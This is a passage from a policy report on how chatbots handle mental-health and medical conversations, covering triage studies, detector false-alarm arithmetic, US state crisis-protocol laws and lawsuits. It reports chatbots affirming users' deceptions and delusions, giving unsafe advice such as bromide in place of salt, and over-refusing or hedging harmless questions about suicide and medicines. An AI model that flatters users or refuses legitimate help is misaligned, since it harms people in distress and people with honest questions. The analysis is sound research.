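A person with a delusion may not seek help for it. Someone who believes a neighbour is sending coded messages may instead ask a chatbot to decode them, and a chatbot that does so makes things worse. Chatbots tend to agree with people. Peart and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and others in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving someone.

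Chatbots do much better when a message lays out the symptoms and asks how urgent they are. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested this with 112 invented psychiatric cases, including psychosis and mania. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, but still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours each time. Of all their mistakes, 97% were on the side of caution. Several of the missed emergencies involved people who were deteriorating badly but had not mentioned suicide or violence.

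That test gave each chatbot a complete account, typically of more than 500 words, and told it that the task was psychiatric triage. In ordinary use, a chatbot must first recognize that there is a psychiatric problem. In Peart and colleagues' psychosis conversations, the same four models again responded more weakly when the signs were spread out, while the two Claude models changed much less.

Human therapists make mistakes with these messages too. Moore and colleagues gave the same descriptions of common mental health symptoms to language models and to sixteen therapists. The models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, while the therapists did so 7% of the time.

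OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. In the company's tests, GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's rules for delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. There is no particular reason to doubt these figures, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and according to Peart and colleagues, users in the test conversations state their distress clearly.

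### Medical questions

The best-known injury from a chatbot's medical information is a poisoning that three American doctors described in a 2025 case report. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He was paranoid when he arrived at hospital and later hallucinated. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer to a question that didn't mention food. The case shows that a conversation with a chatbot can contribute to a serious injury, but not how often this happens.

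Rates of unsafe advice vary widely across larger tests. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 replies to 222 questions about everyday medicine and judged 5% of Claude's replies unsafe, compared with 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama 3. Providers have since replaced these models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test with questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of high-risk cases in 8% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each of those percentages is based on only 50 replies, so the ranking is uncertain.

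*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a health service OpenAI launched in January 2026 underestimated 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies), telling patients to see a doctor within a day or two when they should have gone straight to hospital. All 64 replies were to just four case descriptions covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the service made no such errors in 128 replies. A banner offering a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients.

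Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, and 50% of the time when they answered a patient's message in ordinary prose. But every one of those prose answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and the graders had to decide whether that counted as an emergency. Because changing the form of the answer roughly tripled the error rate, 52% is a poor number to put in the preamble of a bill. However, they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that it is safe.

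### What happens when real people ask

In nearly all of these tests, researchers or other language models wrote the user's messages, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a medical problem as it might arise at home, and asked them what conditions might explain it and what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

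When given the full description and used alone, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at deciding what to do than the control group, which used ordinary web searching, and they were worse at identifying the problem. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

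In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they typically offered more than one possibility, and users were bad at choosing between them. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

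This matters for a law aimed at outputs because much of the trouble lay outside the chatbot's replies. Suppose a user mentions a headache but not that it came on suddenly. A reply that is sensible for the headache described could be disastrous for the patient. Or suppose the chatbot lists three possible causes, one of them correct, and the user settles on a harmless one. A regulator who read either conversation might find no forbidden answer, and a provider that had tested its model on complete descriptions could cite a success rate of nearly 95%.

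Doctors deal with missing information by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Requiring providers to test their chatbots with members of the public, and to check whether the chatbots ask for missing information, would address the failure that Bean and colleagues found, but a list of prohibited answers would not. The objection is weaker against a ban on encouraging suicide, because a reply that urges someone to die is wrong whatever the user left out.

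All three models in the study are now old, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but confirming this would require tests with people. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the humans, and the simulated results hardly predicted which cases the humans would get wrong.

Bad advice does harm only if people act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how much of a £97 lottery prize participants decided to give to charity. Some had discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person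 and some with nobody. Giving away a prize is very different from deciding whether to go to hospital, but lawmakers still shouldn't assume that every bad answer leads to a bad decision.

### How many people are asking

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million in December 2025. At that size, about 1.3 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 600,000 would show signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

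These figures count people in distress, whether or not they got a bad reply. If ChatGPT mishandled even 1% of the first group, that would be about 13,000 people a week.

Many more people ask for help with ordinary unhappiness. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a slightly differently worded survey a year earlier. Of these users, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. That is encouraging, but people like being agreed with and can't easily tell good advice from flattery. And 63.3% of these users had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, so no parent, friend or doctor could have noticed a bad answer.

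Adults use chatbots for the same purposes. In a late-2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, summarised by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two-thirds of those had used a general-purpose assistant instead of a dedicated app. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) found that one in three Americans aged 18 to 29 had used generative AI for matters related to alcohol or drugs, mainly to look up information. If a chatbot refuses to answer, some of these people may go to a doctor, but others will ask a friend or a web forum, or take the drug without asking anyone.

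### What the alternatives are

For many people the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait for mental health care. Peart and colleagues cite figures for England and the United States. In England, only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported getting medication or therapy in 2023. The British Medical Association estimated that 1.7 million people in England were on mental health waiting lists in 2025. In a survey of more than 14,000 users of community mental health services, 42% said they had got worse while waiting. In the United States, 157 million people live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals.

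Chatbots don't mostly serve people who have nobody else. In the Mental Health UK survey, 41% of users said they used a chatbot because it was easy, while 24% gave long waits as a reason. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have used a chatbot. For them, a ban would remove an addition to their care rather than their only support.

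There is good evidence that a chatbot designed for treatment can help. In the Therabot trial, published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a therapy chatbot for four weeks or to wait. The users improved more than those who waited, and users with depression reported symptoms about half as severe as before, on average. A waiting list is a weak comparison for a new treatment, but it is realistic here because many patients would otherwise be waiting. Staff monitored the conversations and intervened when necessary, so the trial provides much less evidence about a general-purpose assistant that nobody is monitoring.

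Elbarbary and colleagues find the same divide in research on suicide. In a small randomised trial in emergency departments, a purpose-built chatbot called Jaspr Health improved the care that suicidal patients received. But none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots responded adequately to a simulated suicidal crisis. Therapy laws like those in Illinois and Nevada may therefore block the kind of chatbot with the best evidence behind it, though that evidence doesn't support selling untested apps.

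Users of ordinary chatbots report both benefits and harms. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, though Elbarbary and colleagues rate the survey as having a high risk of bias. Among the chatbot users in the Mental Health UK survey, 20% said that a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, 11% said that it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Subtracting the harms from the benefits wouldn't give a meaningful result, because people who say they avoided a crisis are guessing what would have happened otherwise, and the people harmed most may have died before the survey.

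### Why counting incidents can't settle it

Both sides can cite real cases, including deaths that led to lawsuits and users who say a chatbot saved their lives. Collecting more of these cases won't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of people who get hurt.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that about 18% of ChatGPT's users, or around 150 million people, live in the United States. The American suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000. If these users died by suicide at that rate, there would be more than 20,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody, and some of those people would have confided in it beforehand. A few dozen recorded deaths after such conversations are therefore compatible with chatbots causing suicides, preventing them, or both. A transcript may give strong reason to think that a chatbot contributed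 to a particular death, but incident databases don't include people who survived because they talked to one.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this. Distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so if users are more suicidal than other people, the distress may have come first. Collecting reports of both benefits and harms has a similar weakness. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11,245 perceived benefits and 10,852 perceived harms from Reddit posts about AI companions. The similar totals mean very little, because they depend on who chose to post.

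Trends are also misleading because the number of users keeps changing. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million to about 850 million during 2025, so the rate of harm per user would have had to fall by about 65% to keep the total number of people harmed the same. A regulator can therefore be right that more people are getting hurt even if a provider is right that its chatbot has become much safer.

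### The comparison that would help

Studies need to compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot, and to cover everything that happens to both groups, good and bad. The closest example is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study at a large public hospital in China that randomly offered some outpatients a chatbot to consult before their appointment and then followed the medical records of more than 10,000 visits.

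Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but across everyone offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. These changes matched the chatbot's advice, which attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to chatbot companies' fear of liability, because a company may be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended but not over an unnecessary blood test.

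Patients with access didn't do noticeably worse. They were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though that result could be due to chance. They were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's instructions. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the patients were better off overall, which seems right, since some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary and others may have been needed. The study matters to legislatures because it found that a provider's caution changes what happens to patients. A law that makes chatbots more cautious will therefore have medical effects, and some of them could be bad.

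Most other trials don't compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app, found that people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a specially designed chatbot than after using a simpler one. The study can't show whether either chatbot is better than none.

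The comparison is much harder for suicide. Deaths are so rare that a trial in the general population would need to follow roughly ten million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change. Researchers also could not stop the control group from opening ChatGPT on their phones. A more practical trial would recruit people on a waiting list for mental health care, offer half of them a chatbot with a particular set of safeguards, and record suicide attempts, emergency visits and whether participants eventually started treatment. These events are far more common than deaths in that group, so thousands of participants might be enough.

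Nine states' companion-chatbot laws take effect during 2027 while many other states have none, so researchers could also compare how emergency visits for self-harm change in the two groups. They would need to know how much people in each state use the chatbots and how often the safeguards activate, and only the providers currently have those numbers.

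## Duties to prevent dangerous answers

Several state laws require providers to report how often their chatbots refer users to a crisis line, and some of those numbers will soon be public. The reports are part of a crisis protocol, the most common of three designs for laws meant to stop dangerous answers before they hurt anyone. The second design is a reasonable-measures duty, which a careful provider can meet even if a harmful reply gets through. The third is an output ban, which a provider violates if a harmful reply gets through, however careful it was.

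### What the crisis protocols require

New York's protocol requirement is the simplest. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a section of the state's AI companion law, bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers the user to a crisis service such as 988, the national hotline. The section sets no clinical standard and doesn't cover what the provider should do if the user ignores the message.

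Other states require more than New York does. The table compares New York's clause with those in the California Legislature's first companion law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* and the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Colorado's row also uses the Colorado Department of Law's draft rules from August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

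| State | How to detect risk | After the referral | Harmful replies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "Reasonable efforts" | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| California | "Evidence-based methods" | No rule | Protocol must prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" | Protocol online; yearly referral count to the state from July 2027 |
| Hawaii | "Evidence-based methods" | No rule | Reasonable measures against encouraging serious injury to another person | Yearly report to the state from 2028 |
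| Oregon (from 2027) | "Evidence-based methods" | Further intervention, based on "clinical best practices and expertise" | Protocol must prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm | Protocol and yearly referral count online |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | "Evidence-based method" | Escalation for repeated or severe signs | Provider must report how it prevents replies that encourage or help with suicide or self-harm | Yearly report to the attorney general, which the state publishes |
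| Georgia (from July 2027) | "Reasonable methods", which must also cover eating disorders and violence | Escalation for repeated or severe signs | Reasonable measures against "encouraging, instructing, or normalizing" severe harm | Plain-language summary and yearly referral count |

Small differences in wording could matter a lot. California's phrase "suicide content" could cover a chatbot asking whether the user is thinking of suicide. From July 2027, providers there must also report protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Taken literally, this would rule out the referral that the same law requires. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a nervous provider might block these responses before a court rules. Oregon's "encourages" is much better. Georgia's "normalizing" creates a milder version of California's problem, because it could cover telling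 someone that many people have suicidal thoughts and recover, as counsellors often do.

Hawaii's law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging violence against other people, but has no matching duty to stop it from encouraging the user's suicide. The law only makes providers report their protocols against encouraging suicide, as if another clause already required those protocols.

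### What counts as evidence-based

The Colorado draft defines "evidence-based method" in the most detail. Researchers must have validated the method and tested how many real cases it catches and how many people it wrongly flags. The examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and one question from a standard depression questionnaire. Both rely on a person's answers to set questions and don't detect risk in a conversation about something else. A provider would have to make the chatbot ask those questions, or show that its software reaches similar conclusions from ordinary chat.

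That may not currently be possible. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson reports knowing of no method that predicts suicidal intent accurately and at scale outside clinical settings. In one test described there, a user said they had been wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical topic and offered no crisis resources.

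Clinicians find predicting suicide hard too. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The judgements weren't necessarily careless, since most people judged to be at low or no immediate risk don't die by suicide. But a law that holds software to a clinical standard shouldn't assume that clinicians can reliably tell who is in danger.

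The New York and California protocols start when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they miss distress that emerges indirectly, as Peart and colleagues point out. In one study they cite, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. To address this, the Colorado draft asks providers to explain how they handle implicit signs and risk that builds up over repeated conversations. Crisis protocols also do little about dangerous advice unrelated to a crisis, such as replacing table salt with sodium bromide.

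### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms, because real risk is rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,500 out of 1,000,000 conversations involve a real risk of suicide or self-harm. This 0.15% share comes from OpenAI's estimate, although OpenAI counted users in a week rather than conversations. The detector catches 90% of the risky conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

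| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No real risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, about 12%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 90% of real cases, it could wrongly flag only about one in 740 harmless conversations. The false alarms would also be spread unevenly, since a crime novelist or a nurse on a poisons ward might set off the detector every day, while most people never would.

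Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the provider does next. It is probably good enough for showing a helpline number, because most people who get the message by mistake lose only a few seconds, though a few may be offended. The main danger is that users who see the number too often will stop noticing it.

Ending the conversation is much harder to justify. It would cut off nearly 10,000 people who were in no danger. Even a perfect detector wouldn't solve the problem, because ending the chat with someone who is suicidal may take away the only listener they have at that moment. Ending it makes more sense when the chatbot has started to encourage the user, but even then the provider should offer a person to talk to. According to Hanson, none of the state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

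Calling the police on every alarm would be reckless. Nearly nine visits in ten would go to somebody who was not at risk, and an unexpected visit from armed officers can be frightening or dangerous. Human review would reduce the number of false alarms, but checking the 11,335 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 945 hours. If reviewers passed on 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, police would receive about 1,780 reports, and more than a quarter would still be wrong. A provider should therefore call the police only when there are signs of immediate danger, such as a stated plan and time. According to Rumage (2025), in *California Is Cracking Down on ‘Companion Chatbots’ With This New Law*, OpenAI has announced a policy of this kind for minors. It would try to reach a parent if a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, and contact law enforcement if it detected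 possible imminent harm.

### What the reports will show

A count of referrals alone is nearly useless, because it could double if more users were in distress, if the detector improved, or if the detector raised more false alarms. The Colorado draft would partly fix this by requiring providers to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who were at risk. In the illustration, that share is 12%, which seems very low but is acceptable for a helpline message.

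A provider can also raise its share of correct referrals by detecting fewer real cases. Suppose it adjusts its detector to react only to the most explicit statements, so that it catches 50% of real cases and wrongly flags just 0.05% of the rest. With 750 true alarms and about 500 false ones, the share of correct referrals rises from 12% to 60%. But the detector misses 750 people instead of 150. Under the draft, providers would describe how they measure missed cases but wouldn't have to give a figure for them. The draft should require one, even though providers could only estimate it by checking a sample of conversations that the detector had not flagged.

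None of the six laws requires providers to find out whether people who receive a helpline number call it. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them to report how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a suicide or an attempt followed. Rumage writes that legislators removed that requirement, along with outside audits, and that some safety groups withdrew their support. Providers would have struggled to learn about deaths, but they could count how many users open the link that Oregon's law requires them to show, or ask users later whether they got help. Nepal and colleagues recorded a 99.7% referral rate in scripted conversations, but the users were simulated, so the rate doesn't show whether real people call a helpline after a referral.

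A referral can also count towards the total without being useful. News From The States describes a 2025 investigation by The Verge in which chatbots sent suicidal users to services in the wrong place. Colorado has not budgeted for any extra staff to check for this. In *HB 26-1263* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects the attorney general's office to collect, review and publish the reports with its existing money. The draft rules also need correcting, because they make the first report due on 1 July 2027 but expect it to cover the whole of 2027.

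### Reasonable measures

A duty to take reasonable measures can cover dangers that a crisis protocol does not, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to attack someone else. However, it is hard to tell which measures count as reasonable before something goes wrong.

Colorado's draft gives a useful answer, though for a duty that protects only minors. The state would consider whether the provider regularly tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios, whether they still worked after the model or product changed, and whether the provider acted on users' reports and promptly fixed the weaknesses it found. None of these factors is specific to children. Testing after each update is particularly important because providers replace their models so often. Realistic scenarios should include users who reveal their distress gradually.

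For some content shown to minors, Colorado uses the stricter phrase "technically feasible". The campaign group Healthier Colorado (2026) argues that this excludes cost as a consideration, so a provider must adopt any safeguard that the technology allows. The draft's factors support this reading, since they include not offering the chatbot at all as an alternative. Under a reasonable-measures duty, a provider could argue that a safeguard would cost too much for the little harm it prevents.

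Under a flexible duty, a victim or regulator who has only the conversation can't tell whether the provider was careless, because the evidence is in the provider's test results and internal messages. The provider also can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. One solution is a safe harbour, which protects a provider that follows specified practices. In its *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, prefers this to prescriptive mandates. Utah's defence for mental health chatbots works in a similar way. A safe harbour gives providers certainty, but it only helps users if the state updates the list of practices, because companies will otherwise keep running old tests on new models.

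### Banning the answer itself

Under an output ban, a regulator can prove a violation from the transcript alone, without searching company records or knowing how the model works. The ban also gives providers a stronger reason than a reasonable-measures duty does to keep improving their safeguards after they have met the industry's usual standard.

Even an excellent provider would break the law constantly. About 1.3 million ChatGPT users a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot gave only one of every 10,000 of them a forbidden reply, it would commit 130 violations a week. A provider could reduce this number further, but past a certain point the cheapest way is to stop discussing suicide.

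Broad definitions make this worse. The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2415*, as introduced, defined "mental health advice" to include any response "purporting to diagnose, treat, mitigate, or address emotional distress". Suggesting a walk to somebody who has had a bad day would qualify. A ban using that definition would prevent nearly all helpful conversation about feelings, along with the dangerous kind.

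The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three consumer, privacy and children's groups, would require a provider to ensure that using its chatbot causes no injury. The provider would be liable for any injury the chatbot caused, even if it had taken "all reasonable care". This differs from both an output ban and a reasonable-measures duty. The provider would be liable for a sensible reply that caused an injury, but not for a bad reply that caused none.

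### A question about bridges

Peart and colleagues mention a test message in which a user talks about losing a job and then wants the names of New York bridges more than 25 metres high. Suppose two companion apps both reply with sympathy and a list of bridges. One comes from a careful provider that tests its safeguards every month and has a detector that usually catches such messages but missed this one. The other comes from a careless provider that never built a detector.

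New York's crisis protocol law requires reasonable efforts, not success, so the careful provider has probably complied. The list hardly affects the result for either provider. The careless provider was already breaking the law before anyone asked about bridges, and would be in violation even if the user had never hinted at suicide.

The list would matter more under Georgia's reasonable-measures clause. A court would first have to decide whether naming bridges amounts to "instructing" someone in severe harm, which is doubtful. If it does, only the careful provider can defend itself with its test results.

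An output ban on supplying the means of suicide would make both providers liable if it covered the list, and the careful provider's tests would be no defence. If the ban covered only encouragement, neither provider would be liable, not even the careless one, because the reply was kind and accurate.

A reply telling the user that everyone would be better off without them is an easier case, because the output ban clearly covers it. Georgia's clause also covers it, though the careful provider would keep its defence. New York's protocol has no rule against the reply, so the companion law would penalise a provider only for failing to look for the signs and refer the user to help. This is a serious weakness in a protocol that isn't combined with a duty about what the chatbot says.

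### The case for making providers act

Providers are often the only ones who can see the danger, because most young people who ask chatbots for advice when they are upset tell nobody else, while the provider's software processes every message. Providers can also change the product for everyone at once, whereas warnings to parents and school lessons reach people one at a time. They also offer the product, often for money, to a public that they know includes people in crisis. OpenAI's own estimates make it difficult for a provider of that size to deny knowing this.

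Winters and colleagues compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash. Makers of these products have to prevent injuries, and it would be strange to exempt makers of software that talks to suicidal people. The comparison works well for duties to test, monitor and fix faults, but less well for bans on particular replies. A charger that catches fire is dangerous in any house, while a list of bridges is dangerous to a suicidal user but useful to others.

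Supporters of Colorado's law argued that chatbots, unlike real people, have no legal duty to consider a user's well-being, according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. But American law rarely requires people to help a stranger in danger, although therapists do owe a duty to their patients. The better argument for giving providers a duty is that they designed the chatbot.

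Healthier Colorado also cites a study in which more than 40% of young people who had sought mental health advice from AI said it had never directed them to professional help or crisis resources. Many of them may have had only minor worries, such as nerves about an exam. The figure would be far more worrying if it covered only people who had mentioned suicide.

### Deciding what is dangerous

Critics object, with good evidence, that nobody can define a dangerous answer in advance. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly. Some gave more weight to safety, others to keeping the person talking or to the person's culture. If psychiatrists can't agree about a reply they have read, a provider can't be expected to predict how a court will judge one that its model hasn't written yet.

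But the disagreement is worse for some replies than for others. Psychiatrists are unlikely to defend a reply that urges a patient to die. A legislature can ban encouragement of suicide, which has a fairly clear meaning, and use a reasonable-measures duty for everything that depends on judgement. Some cases will still be difficult, such as a chatbot that agrees with a user's bleak view of life without recommending anything.

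### Facts that anyone can look up

Much of what a chatbot might say is already in libraries and search results, including the heights of bridges and the doses at which common medicines become poisonous. If a determined person can find a fact in a minute, stopping a chatbot from stating it may protect nobody, while everyone else loses a convenient source.

The argument is a good one for isolated facts, but less so for conversations. Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot may have been told that the user lost a job that morning. It can also answer follow-up questions, adapt the information to the user's situation and clear up doubts that might have made the user stop. Having to look elsewhere can save lives, because it gives the person time and many suicidal crises pass, though a search may also lead to a forum where people encourage suicide.

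Unlike a reference book, a chatbot can urge a particular person to act. The availability of the same facts elsewhere is therefore no defence for a chatbot that pushes someone towards suicide, and only a partial defence for one that ignores obvious signs of danger. But it is an argument against laws that forbid a topic outright. In the bromide case, a warning that people must not eat the substance would have been safer than the answer the doctors got from ChatGPT, and more useful than a refusal.

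### When caution does harm

Penalties give providers a reason to have their chatbots refuse questions. Georgia's law, for example, has no fine for refusing to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, but the state can fine a provider up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. It treats each day and each affected user as a separate violation, so a known failure that affected 100 users for ten days could cost up to $10 million.

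Duties to prevent dangerous answers are hardest on people whose honest questions resemble dangerous ones. These include toxicologists, researchers who study self-harm, parents who want to know which pills to lock away, and drug users who will take a drug whether or not they can find out what it interacts with. The duties can also harm people in distress, because someone who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a stock message may conclude that nobody wants to hear about them.

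Gemini 1.5 Pro's reluctance to answer even safe questions about suicide, and the drop in prescriptions in the Chinese hospital trial, partly support this worry. They show that providers can be too cautious and that their caution can affect patients, but they don't measure how much more cautious a new law would make providers. A reporting duty could help. Under the Colorado draft, providers would explain how they distinguish real risk from figures of speech and hypothetical questions, but they would not have to count the harmless questions their chatbots refuse. They could estimate the refusal rate for harmless questions with a fixed set from nurses, researchers and people seeking help. Publishing it beside the rate of dangerous answers would make it easy to see whether a provider had lowered one rate by raising the other.

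A duty to take reasonable measures puts less pressure on providers to make their chatbots refuse to answer than a ban on certain outputs does, because a provider can point to its precautions when something goes wrong. A requirement to follow a crisis protocol creates even less pressure, as long as the chatbot is allowed to keep talking after it shows the helpline number.

### The privacy cost of looking for danger

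To find the 1,500 risky conversations in the illustration, the provider has to scan all one million and infer things about users' mental health. Hanson notes that some states restrict such inferences. Washington, for example, requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts but also has a health privacy law that limits what companies may do with health information they infer. Providers may also want real conversations to train better detectors, and these are hard to anonymize without removing the details that show how people express distress.

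Scanning alone adds little intrusion, because the model has to process every message to answer it. The intrusion is much greater when a provider keeps the result, shows the conversation to an employee or passes it to the police. In practice, rules about escalation require providers to keep at least some record of users' mental health, even though those users never agreed to become patients. Colorado's draft, for example, defines "repeated" signs of crisis as signs that recur throughout a user's interactions, and a provider can't respond to them without a record of the earlier ones.

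Surveillance could also make detection less effective. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had a clinical interview with a virtual human. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who thought they were interacting with a person. If users learn that a stranger may read what they type, some will probably say less, and those who most fear a visit from the police may be in the most danger.

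Legislatures can reduce these drawbacks without giving up detection. They could let providers record the date and level of risk instead of keeping the conversation, require them to delete that record after a few weeks, and forbid its use for advertising. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would also require the government to get a wiretap warrant before forcing a provider to hand over chat logs, but it would still let providers keep those logs for up to ten years, which is a long time to store conversations from a personal crisis.

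## Lawsuits and liability after someone is hurt

Liability law lets a provider choose its own precautions, and if someone is hurt, a court decides whether the provider must pay. Crisis protocols and output bans instead tell the provider in advance what to do. Dozens of people have already sued under existing tort and consumer-protection law. Judges have let some of these cases proceed, but none of the leading American cases has reached a verdict, so the accounts of what the chatbots did are still allegations.

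### What a claimant must prove

Claimants usually bring several claims at once, and each requires different proof.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The provider owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused the injury | Whether a provider must protect users from themselves, or strangers from users |
| Defective design | A product's unsafe design caused the injury | Whether a chatbot is a product, and what counts as its design |
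| Failure to warn | The maker did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have helped | Whether a user in crisis, or a parent, would have acted on a warning |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers | Whether a word like "safe" is a factual claim or vague praise |

To prove negligence, a claimant needs evidence of what the company knew and did. A design claim usually falls under strict liability, so the maker can be liable even if it was careful. California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second test helps claimants a great deal because the provider has most of the evidence about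 a chatbot's risks.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google in October 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the fullest public account of her allegations, which the judge had to assume were true. Sewell was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and to one described as a "licensed CBT therapist". He withdrew to his bedroom and left his basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the chatbots, blamed social media.

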